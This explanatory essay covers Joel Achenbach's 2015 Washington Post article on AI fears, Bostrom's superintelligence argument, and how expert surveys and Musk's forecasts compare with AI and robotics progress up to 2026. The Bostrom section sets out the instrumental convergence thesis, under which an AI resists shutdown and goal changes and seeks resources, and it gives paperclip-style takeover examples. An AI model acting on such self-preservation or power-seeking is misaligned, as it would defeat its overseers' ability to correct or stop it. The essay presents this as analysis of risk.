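# Joel Achenbach's "The A.I. Anxiety" (Washington Post, December 2015) and how its forecasts have fared

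## What did the article report, and what debate did it enter?

"The A.I. Anxiety", a feature article by the American journalist Joel Achenbach, appeared in The Washington Post on 27 December 2015. It examines the fear that machines might one day become more intelligent than people and escape human control. Achenbach set the warnings of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk against the views of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers who thought them premature. He left the Post in August 2025 after 35 years and has since written about AI for The Atlantic. This account of the article relies on contemporary descriptions of it.

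The fear was much older than the article. In a lecture, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) traces it to Alan Turing, who in 1951 imagined machines that think better than people do. Turing thought that even if we could keep them in check by switching off the power now and then, we should feel humbled as a species, and that the danger "can give us anxiety". In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism that later writers have relied on. Because designing machines is itself intellectual work, a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called this hypothesised rapid rise in capability an "intelligence explosion".

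### Bostrom's argument

The idea returned to public notice with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), which, according to the Financial Times, reached The New York Times bestseller list and won a strong recommendation from Bill Gates. By superintelligence Bostrom means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The breadth matters. An earlier paper, Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, rules out Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, because it was good at only one thing. It also rules out the scientific community, which can do what no single scientist can but is too loosely joined to count as one intellect. (You cannot hold a conversation with it.)

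The argument has four steps, and a reader can accept some of them without the rest.

Bostrom begins with the claim that machines may surpass us. In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), a review of Bostrom's book, Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, lists the routes Bostrom considers: computer emulation of human brains, genetic enhancement, links between brains and machines, large networks of people and computers, and AI proper. Bostrom thinks AI is the most plausible because people can copy and edit software and give it more memory and faster processors, none of which they can easily do with a brain. He also sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level. The gap between a village idiot and Einstein, which looks large to us, may be small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. Bostrom is cautious about timing, giving human-level AI, which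 can do most intellectual work about as well as people, a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, another review, noted that any such date is difficult to set because researchers do not agree on what intelligence is.

The rise from human level to superintelligence may then be fast. In 2003 Bostrom thought it might take days rather than years. The book puts the reasoning into a simple ratio:

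rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

In Bostrom's model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While human engineers do the work, optimisation power grows only as fast as they can add people and money. Bostrom's "crossover point" comes when the system becomes the main source of its own improvement. From then on, optimisation power rises with the system's intelligence. If it rises in proportion and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises just as quickly, there is no explosion and the system improves at a steady pace.

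Much therefore depends on quantities that nobody had measured, and the critics Brundage cites focused on these. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suspected that recalcitrance would climb steeply. Research might hit a wall of "exponentially growing complexities" and produce computers as smart as people, with quicker access to more knowledge, but far short of superintelligence. The researcher Katja Grace doubted that more effort would bring better results, having found surprisingly little evidence that technologies advance faster when they receive more funding. The economist Robin Hanson disputed the idea that one machine would pull away from everyone else. Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for having many good mental modules, so there is "no one place to improve it", and that innovations come from all over the economy. Brundage concluded that the book hardly settles the matter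 but shows an intelligence explosion to be possible enough to deserve research. That seems a fair verdict on the evidence of 2015, and Bostrom had not ruled out a slow rise.

A third claim, which Bostrom (2012) calls the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine could have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only final goal. The natural objection is that such an intelligent machine would see that this goal was pointless. Bostrom replies that he uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Even if there are moral truths, and anyone who fully grasps them feels moved to obey them, a machine might be a superb planner and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom cites the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, who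 imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom grants that such a man may be irrational, but argues that he need not lack intelligence in this narrow sense.

The thesis is only about what is possible, so it gives no reason to think that engineers would build a machine with a foolish goal. Bostrom's separate reason for thinking so is that a simple goal would be easier to write into a machine than anything resembling human values.

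Bostrom then explains how a system's sub-goals could lead to disaster. Some things help with almost any final goal, so a capable planner will tend to pursue them whatever its own goal is. It has a reason to preserve itself and to resist changes to its goal, because it won't reach that goal if it is destroyed or given a different one. It also has a reason to seek more resources and better technology, which help with nearly everything. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. The field's best-known illustration of how this could combine with a badly chosen goal comes from the 2003 paper, in which a superintelligence that aims only to make as many paperclips as possible turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It acts without malice, but its programmers made a mistake about its goal and noticed only when it was too capable for them to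 stop.

Less silly goals can fail in the same way. Brundage repeats an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which a machine told to keep people "safe and happy" seals them all in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Bostrom also considers the obvious precautions, such as building an "oracle" that can only answer questions, and finds most of them more dangerous than they look.

Bostrom had earlier called this sort of outcome an existential risk. His 2002 paper *Existential Risks* defines the term as a risk that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The definition therefore includes extinction as well as a world in which people survive but permanently lose most of what they might have become.

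Bostrom saw benefits in the technology as well as dangers. In his 2003 paper, he expected that a well-made superintelligence could end disease and poverty and help humanity through other existential risks. He concluded that the overall risk is probably lowest if people build one as soon as possible, though "with great care". Readers of his book disagreed about what he was asking for. In *Superintelligence*, an essay that appeared shortly before Achenbach's article, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) took Bostrom to want heavy regulation of advanced AI, and perhaps its restriction to a small set of government-approved researchers. Brundage found few concrete suggestions in the book.

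Wilks and Bostrom also differed over the role of science fiction in the worry. Wilks held that it had been a motive in Bostrom's revival of the idea. Bostrom (2015) had already complained in *A Difficult Topic* that it was other people who kept bringing up novels and films when discussing machine intelligence. He found this bizarre and thought most of them formed opinions too quickly.

### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

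The philosopher's book became news because famous people took up its theme. In August 2014 Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October, at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), an audience member asked about AI, and Musk guessed that it was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", as Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, quotes his widely repeated remark that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". Musk added that in the stories, the man with the pentagram and the holy water is always sure that he can control the demon, and it does not work out. He asked for international regulation of the technology. He was also investing in AI companies,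 including Vicarious, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*.

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave his own warning within six weeks. The BBC had asked him about an improved version of the system he used to speak, which contained a simple form of AI, but he went much further and said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". His reasoning, reported in Silicon Republic's *Stephen Hawking* (2014), was a short version of Good's intelligence explosion. He said the machine would "redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate", and people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, where the warning first appeared, also reported that others were less gloomy.

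In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new Boston non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference on the future of AI, and many leading AI researchers signed an open letter calling for work on making AI systems "robust and beneficial". Musk then gave the institute $10 million for a worldwide grants programme. Most of it was for technical research, according to CSER (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Musk advised; the rest was for economics, law, ethics and policy. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Musk saw himself as supporting the experts, not lecturing them. But a researcher could sign a letter asking for AI that does what people want and still think Bostrom's scenario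 remote.

By July the institute had chosen 37 projects. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions one of them, a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control", which is a more immediate and ordinary concern than superintelligence. Another $1.5 million was for a joint Oxford and Cambridge research centre. The money came from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and helped to pay for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) said that the grant would make that institute the world's largest to work on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human machines. Musk was therefore already helping to fund Bostrom's research when Achenbach grouped the two men among those alarmed about AI.

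On 11 December 2015, Musk, the investor Sam Altman and several AI researchers announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that would build advanced AI itself and try to make it benefit everyone. Achenbach's article came out sixteen days later.

### The article and its readers

Achenbach talked to people from both camps and to some who did not fit neatly into either. The fullest list is in *Who's In Control?* (Conn, 2015), which the Future of Life Institute posted the day the article was published. It includes Bostrom; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI; Marvin Minsky, who helped found the field in the 1950s; and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and one of the institute's founders. MIT News adds Daniela Rus, an MIT roboticist, who told Achenbach that household jobs such as loading the dishwasher were still surprisingly hard for machines.

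Ariel Conn, who wrote the institute's post, thought the article's central question was "Are we fully in control of our technology?" That question is broader than whether superintelligence is coming, because it also covers autonomous weapons and ordinary software errors, which Conn thought the press too often neglected. Achenbach wrote that the machines "are not on the verge of taking over" and that the subject was "rife with speculation and perhaps a whiff of hysteria". As a near-term concern, he suggested "superstupidity", his word for the opposite of superintelligence, in which complex automated systems fail in ways that nobody foresaw.

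None of this contradicts Bostrom, who had not said that machines were about to take over. A few months earlier, Brundage had complained about a run of opinion pieces that tried to refute Musk and Gates by listing what current AI could not do. Such lists miss the point of Bostrom's book, which is that highly intelligent systems may be decades away, or more, and that keeping them safe is hard enough to justify starting the research now. Bostrom could agree with much of what critics said if by "premature" they meant that it was too early to be frightened. They disagreed with him if they meant that it was too early even to study the problem. Some critics went further. One Oxford academic who had worked with Bostrom told the Financial Times that runaway superintelligence would not make a list of the ten gravest existential threats.

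Conn called the article "a balanced look" at AI and was pleased that it covered the institute's achievements that year. The praise carries some weight, because the institute was on the worried side and might have resented the phrase "whiff of hysteria". But the article had treated the institute well, and Achenbach had interviewed one of its founders.

*The AI Anxiety*, an anonymous reader's summary on the technology site Slashdot, made the article look more like a rebuttal. It praised Achenbach for keeping "a level head" and reported that "actual experts" dismissed the fears of Hawking and Musk as premature, "and not just slightly premature". Those last two phrases are the reader's own wording, and they overstate the division between the experts and the worried. Russell was as much an expert as anyone in the field, and his name is on the January open letter. Below the summary, one commenter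 put human-level common sense at least fifty years off, and another asked how certain he was and whether he would bet all of humanity on it.

Much of the rest of that discussion was about jobs. Two days after the article, a veteran engineer took up the subject in a column for people who build embedded computer systems. He doubted that piling up computing power amounts to thinking, and he spent little time on the threat of superintelligent machines wreaking havoc. He thought job losses were a likelier and much more imminent threat. Driverless vehicles would eliminate the jobs of taxi drivers, lorry drivers and refuse collectors, and he expected machines to replace perhaps a fifth of the workforce within a decade or two.

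## What did Bostrom and Musk forecast, and what happened?

Bostrom and Musk both worried about superintelligence, but Bostrom gave probabilities spread over decades, while Musk named deadlines of two, five or ten years. Press coverage often grouped the two men together, and readers who do the same will judge Bostrom by dates he never gave.

### Bostrom's survey of experts

Bostrom took much of his evidence on timing from other people. While he was writing his book, he and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent a short questionnaire to 549 researchers in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. Some had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and others had attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with something like the breadth of human ability. The rest were members of the Greek association for AI or among the hundred most cited living authors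 in the field. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the full results.

Müller and Bostrom asked experts about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to practise most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". They avoided the phrase "human-level intelligence" because they thought it would put people off. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to name the years by which such a machine would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing.

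| Group | Replies | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years afterwards | Chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 35% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 19% |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 21% |
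| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 31% |

The years and the superintelligence figures are medians. The survey's often-quoted "2040 to 2050" is the range of the four groups' medians. The overall median is at the early end of that range, largely because the AGI enthusiasts sent 72 of the 170 replies.

The questionnaire defined superintelligence as a machine that greatly surpasses every human in most professions. The median respondent gave this a 75% chance of following within thirty years but only a 10% chance within two. Most of these experts therefore did not expect the very fast rise that Bostrom had described in 2003.

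The 31% in the last column is the average probability that respondents gave to a bad outcome, not the share who expected one. It combines 13% for "on balance bad" with 18% for "extremely bad", which the questionnaire equated with existential catastrophe. Good outcomes averaged 52%. The most cited authors put existential catastrophe at 8%, a third of the AGI group's figure. The question was about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence, although the paper's conclusion presents the answer as being about superintelligence.

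The sample may be biased, since about two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three answered, too few to settle whether the sample was biased. The averages also leave out anyone who ticked "never", as 28 people did for the 90% date, so the true median for that date is probably later than 2075. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to "gauge the perception" and that readers should take the results with some grains of salt.

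Nobody can yet say whether the survey was right. A 50% date is a claim that the machine is as likely to come after that year as before it, and 2040 is still fourteen years away. Only the median date for a 10% chance has passed, and that was 2022. No machine could do most human professions by then, but anyone who gives an event a 10% chance should expect it not to happen nine times out of ten. Someone who held the median views would have had to revise them only slightly:

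chance by 2040, given no arrival by 2022 = (50% − 10%) ÷ (100% − 10%) ≈ 44%

If we draw a straight line between the survey's 2022 and 2040 figures, the chance of high-level machine intelligence arriving by the end of 2026 is about 19%. Its arrival this year would have been earlier than the survey suggested, but would not have shown the estimates to be badly wrong.

### Musk's deadlines

In November 2014 Musk posted a comment on Edge, a website where scientists and writers discuss ideas. "The risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe," he wrote. "10 years at most." The comment soon disappeared from the site, but *Elon Musk thinks robots could turn on us* (Benson, 2014) had reported it by 16 November. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reported that Musk's spokespeople confirmed the comment was genuine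 and said he had meant it as a private email to Edge's founder.

The deadlines therefore fell in November 2019 and November 2024. But Musk never defined "something seriously dangerous", and we need a definition to decide whether his forecast came true. Readers noticed this at once. In a forum discussion, *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, one commenter would have counted software that eliminated a tenth of all jobs, or that solved the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. Another replied that ordinary policy could handle such things.

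The rest of Musk's comment supports a strict reading. He said he was not referring to "narrow AI", which does one kind of task. He also wrote that the leading companies believed they could stop bad superintelligences "from escaping into the Internet". He seems to have had in mind a general AI doing serious harm outside its makers' control. That had not happened by November 2019 or by November 2024, so on this reading the forecast was wrong.

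The strict reading of Musk's forecast is fairer, because someone who writes "10 years at most" means to make a claim that could be wrong. A defender could emphasize the words "risk of" and say Musk claimed only that by 2024 there would be some chance of serious danger from AI. That is true, but it could hardly have turned out false, since even a small chance would be enough and a year without incident could not count against it.

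Some news outlets changed Musk's claim. Business Insider ran the headline "Killer Robots Will Be Here Within Five Years", which drops the word "risk" and adds robots that Musk's comment did not mention.

Six days before Achenbach's article, Musk made a forecast that is much easier to check. Korosec (2015), in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*, quotes him as expecting "complete autonomy in approximately two years". He meant level 4 on the American scale of the time, at which the car handles all safety-critical driving for the whole trip. He added the condition that the car should be less likely to have an accident than a human driver. He thought regulators would need about another year, and five or more in some places, so the two-year forecast was only about what the cars could do.

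Musk called autonomy "a much easier problem than people think it is" and did not connect it with the AI he had warned about. To him, a self-driving car was more like a complicated lift, and the hard part was the enormous variety of roads, weather and other drivers. His estimates had also been shrinking. Korosec notes that he had said five or six years only 15 months earlier. Electrek (2015) reported that by October 2015 he was saying three, and that in the same talk he suggested a technology is accelerating if your predictions for it come closer each year. He repeated the two-year timeline in June 2016 (Fortune, 2016).

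In December 2017, Tesla's driver-assistance software still needed a person to watch the road. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, had just begun to run a few cars with nobody at the wheel in a suburb of Phoenix. It opened a driverless taxi service to the general public there in October 2020. When Tesla started its own taxi service in Austin in 2025, an employee rode in the front passenger seat. At the end of 2026, driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but only in areas their operators have chosen. They are still far less capable than the car Korosec described, which could handle any condition on any road.

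Musk's forecast was off by nearly three years if any company's cars in any one place count, and by much more if only Teslas that can drive on roads everywhere count. The estimate he had abandoned, which pointed to 2019 or 2020, was better, so his test of progress had measured his own growing confidence.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI has advanced very quickly, so missed deadlines like these are not a good reason to discount everything Musk said about it. AI agents, programs that carry out long jobs largely by themselves, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The research organisation METR applies a stricter standard, measuring the longest tasks, timed by how long they take a human expert, that AI completes 80% of the time. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasters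 on a panel called LEAP expected that figure to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April.

Mathematics has changed the most. According to Todd, who writes about AI, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had argued in early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, yet he had given a Millennium-type result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey did not expect one until about 2054. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who predicted it.

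In his article, Todd scores 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and finds that most people expected too little progress. The general public and "superforecasters", people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. What they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most predictions. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

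He attributes his low forecasts to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misinterpreted test scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so a test with very low scores may be a few doublings from solved.

Forecasters erred in both directions. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue may prove too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme, has been one of the more accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of its pace.

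Epoch AI, a research institute, judges forecasters more favorably. In its survey about progress during 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test on which another group of forecasters did badly, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The one big miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 62% and AI scored 82%. "Almost everyone" in Todd's title is therefore too strong, though the Cybench forecast was also too low.

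None of this amounts to high-level machine intelligence as Müller and Bostrom defined it. Most professions include some physical work, and in November 2026 the researcher Ege Erdil was still only predicting that AI would control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed some time in 2027. He made the forecast on a podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), where he and *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, compared their expectations. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and expects superintelligence next year. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

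That is also the survey's median date, but Erdil is more bullish than the respondents of 2012 and 2013 were, because full automation is a much higher bar than automating most professions. The philosopher Toby Ord, who helped Müller and Bostrom word their questionnaire, is also more bullish than the respondents were. In an interview with Wiblin, he gives a median of 2038 for "transformative" AI, which could take over the world or at least double the pace of science. Both men are at the cautious end of the current range. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the debate, explains why he expects superintelligence by 2030. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

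These forecasters are not a random sample, and each has a different event in mind, but differing definitions don't fully explain the change. Müller and Bostrom had warned that AI predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", no matter when the question is asked. Their own median, about 27 years ahead, fitted that pattern. If the pattern had held, forecasters today would be naming dates around 2050, but even the cautious ones now name dates more than a decade earlier.

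Bostrom has said little that could be scored. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) quotes him telling a London newspaper in 2025, "It's all happening now." He was impressed by the speed of recent progress and thought the world was on track towards AGI, but he gave no date in these remarks. They are consistent with the "fairly sizeable chance" by mid-century that he gave in his book, but that forecast was vague enough to fit many outcomes.

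Musk has continued to predict dates. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". That did not happen, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026). In August 2026, Musk wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus considers this the same prediction with the date quietly pushed back. That is slightly unfair, because the new prediction excludes physical work and sets a higher bar than beating one person. Marcus has twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars and has had no reply.

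Musk's other statements this year are hard to reconcile. In July he said that AI might surpass human intelligence within five years (Ingham, 2026, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*). In September, a Russian news site reported that he expected AI to surpass people in every field by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest (Jin, 2026, *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*). On 22 November he announced that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived". By Bostrom's definition it has not, because AI does not yet greatly exceed people in virtually all domains. It is still learning to fold laundry, for example. Musk may have been using the term more loosely than Bostrom. He also wrote "Welcome to the singularity" about a claimed improvement in the safety of Tesla's driving software, according to a forum post (srmanuel, 2026, *Welcome to the Singularity*).

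## What did the sceptical researchers say, and how does it look now?

Researchers who thought the warnings premature usually made three claims: superhuman AI was a long way off, machines were still bad at things people find easy, and work on the danger could therefore wait. A reader can accept any one of these without accepting the other two, and some have held up much better than others.

### How far off did researchers think it was?

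Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, was unhappy with the expert surveys in Bostrom's book and organised his own. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent it to 193 of its fellows, researchers with a long record of important work in the field. It had one question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty fellows replied, and AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the split:

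| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni argued that anything more than 25 years away is too far off to foresee, and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Dafoe and Russell (2016) pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that this conclusion does not follow. Allan Dafoe was a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell was one of the researchers Achenbach had interviewed. Etzioni had asked about dates, not threats. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", so his reply helped support a headline saying that experts like him were not worried. Bostrom also thought the dates in his own survey were probably too early. Dafoe and Russell asked whether we should also ignore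 climate change because its worst effects are decades away.

The comparison with climate change is a little generous to their side, since scientists can measure warming as it happens and nobody in 2016 could measure progress towards superintelligence. Dafoe and Russell also relied heavily on a small sample. They wrote that more than half of the highly cited researchers in Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome, but only 29 of them had replied. Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point, though. In his reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that time would tell about the rest.

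We can check only one row of the table so far. The first ten years ended in March 2026 without a superintelligence, as all 80 fellows expected. The six fellows who said 10–25 years will be right if a superintelligence arrives by March 2041.

Katja Grace, who had questioned Bostrom's assumptions about research effort, began a larger series of surveys in the same year. She and her colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had presented work at major AI conferences, and 352 replied. They asked for the date by which unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a much higher bar than the "most human professions" of the Müller and Bostrom survey. They also asked some people when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two questions are nearly the same, but the answers were decades apart in every round:

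| Year of survey | Replies | 50% chance of machines beating workers at every task | 50% chance of machines beating workers in every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2062 | 2139 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Scott Alexander, who wrote about the first survey on his blog Slate Star Codex, thought the 77-year gap between the answers to two wordings of the question made it hard to argue that experts had a firm opinion. Individual experts also differed widely, with some practically certain of such machines by 2035 and others putting the chance at 20% or less by 2100.

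The respondents' forecasts for particular tasks are easier to check. They expected AI to be able to write a high-school essay in ten years, and it took about six. They thought AI was nearly fifty years from doing original high-level mathematics, but it was proving important new theorems within ten years. They expected AI to take longest to learn to do AI research, at eighty years.

The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one researchers had given a year before. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Grace's team also drew its sample from six publication venues instead of two, which makes the results harder to compare. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the sample still left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. According to the review *Artificial General Intelligence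 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the newer survey was still the latest large expert survey on timing in early 2026, when its answers were more than two years old.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives newer dates, collected in April and May 2026 from a smaller and more mixed panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. They considered an AI that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050.

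The "if" is easy to overlook, and it makes the forecast later than it sounds. To find the date with an even chance overall, we need the year by which the conditional forecast reaches

50% ÷ 80% = 62.5%

The experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the answer is around 2057. That date is approximate because medians don't combine exactly. The forecast is cautious, though, and comes from a panel that has tended to underestimate AI.

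At the other extreme are Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Their group wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, and in November they all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They mean roughly the point at which a company would prefer a team of only automated researchers to the world's best human team working without AI. The researchers of 2016 had expected machines to take over AI research almost seventy years later. Lifland and colleagues rely heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast.

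The sceptics were right that superintelligence was more than a decade away. Those who spoke of centuries look badly wrong, although a minority of serious forecasters still expect it to take several decades.

### Clearing the table

The claim that some tasks easy for people are hard for machines has held up best. Daniela Rus told Achenbach, in a passage MIT News quotes, that clearing a dinner table, loading a dishwasher and cleaning a house are "surprisingly difficult for machines". Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University. Tasks that people find intellectually demanding, such as chess, can be fairly easy for a computer, while the skills of a small child are very hard. The usual explanation is that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so we do them without noticing how much work they involve.

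To load a dirty wine glass into a dishwasher, a robot has to find it behind a saucepan, even though the glass is transparent and reflects the room. It has to guess how heavy and slippery the glass is, grip it firmly enough to hold it without breaking it, and adjust within a fraction of a second if it starts to slide. Then it has to find a space in a rack that someone else has half filled, and the dishwasher differs from kitchen to kitchen. Cloth is harder to handle, because a shirt has no fixed shape and most of it is hidden when it crumples.

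Robots also have less data to learn from. Companies building language models could start with an enormous supply of existing text, but no comparable record exists of how hard fingers press on plates. Engineers have to produce much of this data by steering robots by hand or by simulating the physics, which is hardest to get right when two objects touch.

Small errors then compound. If a robot succeeds at each step of a job 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will complete fifty steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time (0.99^50). At 95% per step, that falls to about 8%. A program can often undo a mistake and try again, but a robot that drops a glass also has to clean it up.

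Robot demonstrations have become impressive. In 2025 the American company Figure released films of its humanoid robot folding laundry and loading a dishwasher. Physical Intelligence, a Californian start-up, went further and tested its robots in homes that were not in their training data. The robots put dishes in a sink and made a bed, with some failures. The companies ran these trials themselves, and viewers cannot tell from a film how many attempts came before it.

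Results have been worse on tests set by outsiders. In a 2025 competition run by Stanford researchers, teams entered software to perform fifty long household tasks in simulated homes. The winner earned about 26% of the available credit, including partial credit for unfinished tasks.

The products were further behind. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid home robot, with deliveries promised for 2026. A Wall Street Journal reporter who tried it found that a person in another room was controlling it, and that putting three items in a dishwasher took five minutes. With the owner's permission, 1X planned to have its staff steer the robot through chores it could not yet do. This would also provide data for the robot to learn from. The robots common in homes are vacuum cleaners and mops, which hardly have to handle objects.

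Erdil's forecast of laundry-folding robots for 2027 suggests that the work was close to done but still unfinished in November 2026. Rus has remained optimistic about the machines themselves. Her 2024 book with the writer Gregory Mone, *The Heart and the Chip*, presents robots as tools that will extend what people can do.

Her remark was right, but it was a poor guide to AI's progress in other areas. AI learned to do research mathematics before it learned to load a dishwasher, though a reader in 2015 could easily have expected the opposite. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on capable robots either, because a system that could write software, persuade people and make money might get others to do the physical work. Robots' limitations would slow such a system down, but nobody knows by how much.

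### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known argument for waiting. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. He was making a serious argument, though people often repeat it as a joke about distance. Ng granted that pollution might one day be killing people on a crowded Mars and would then be a pressing problem, but he said "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Someone who wanted to help those future Martians could do little, because the remedy would depend on details of their settlement that nobody yet knows.

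He had reasons to think the details of human-level AI were equally obscure. Translation programs had read nearly all existing text in English and Chinese, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Human learning must therefore work very differently, and human-level AI would need new ideas, so safety research on the software of 2015 might be irrelevant to the eventual machine. Another objection, which Ng made in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, was that leaders were already spending resources on "a phantom" when they should have been preparing for job losses.

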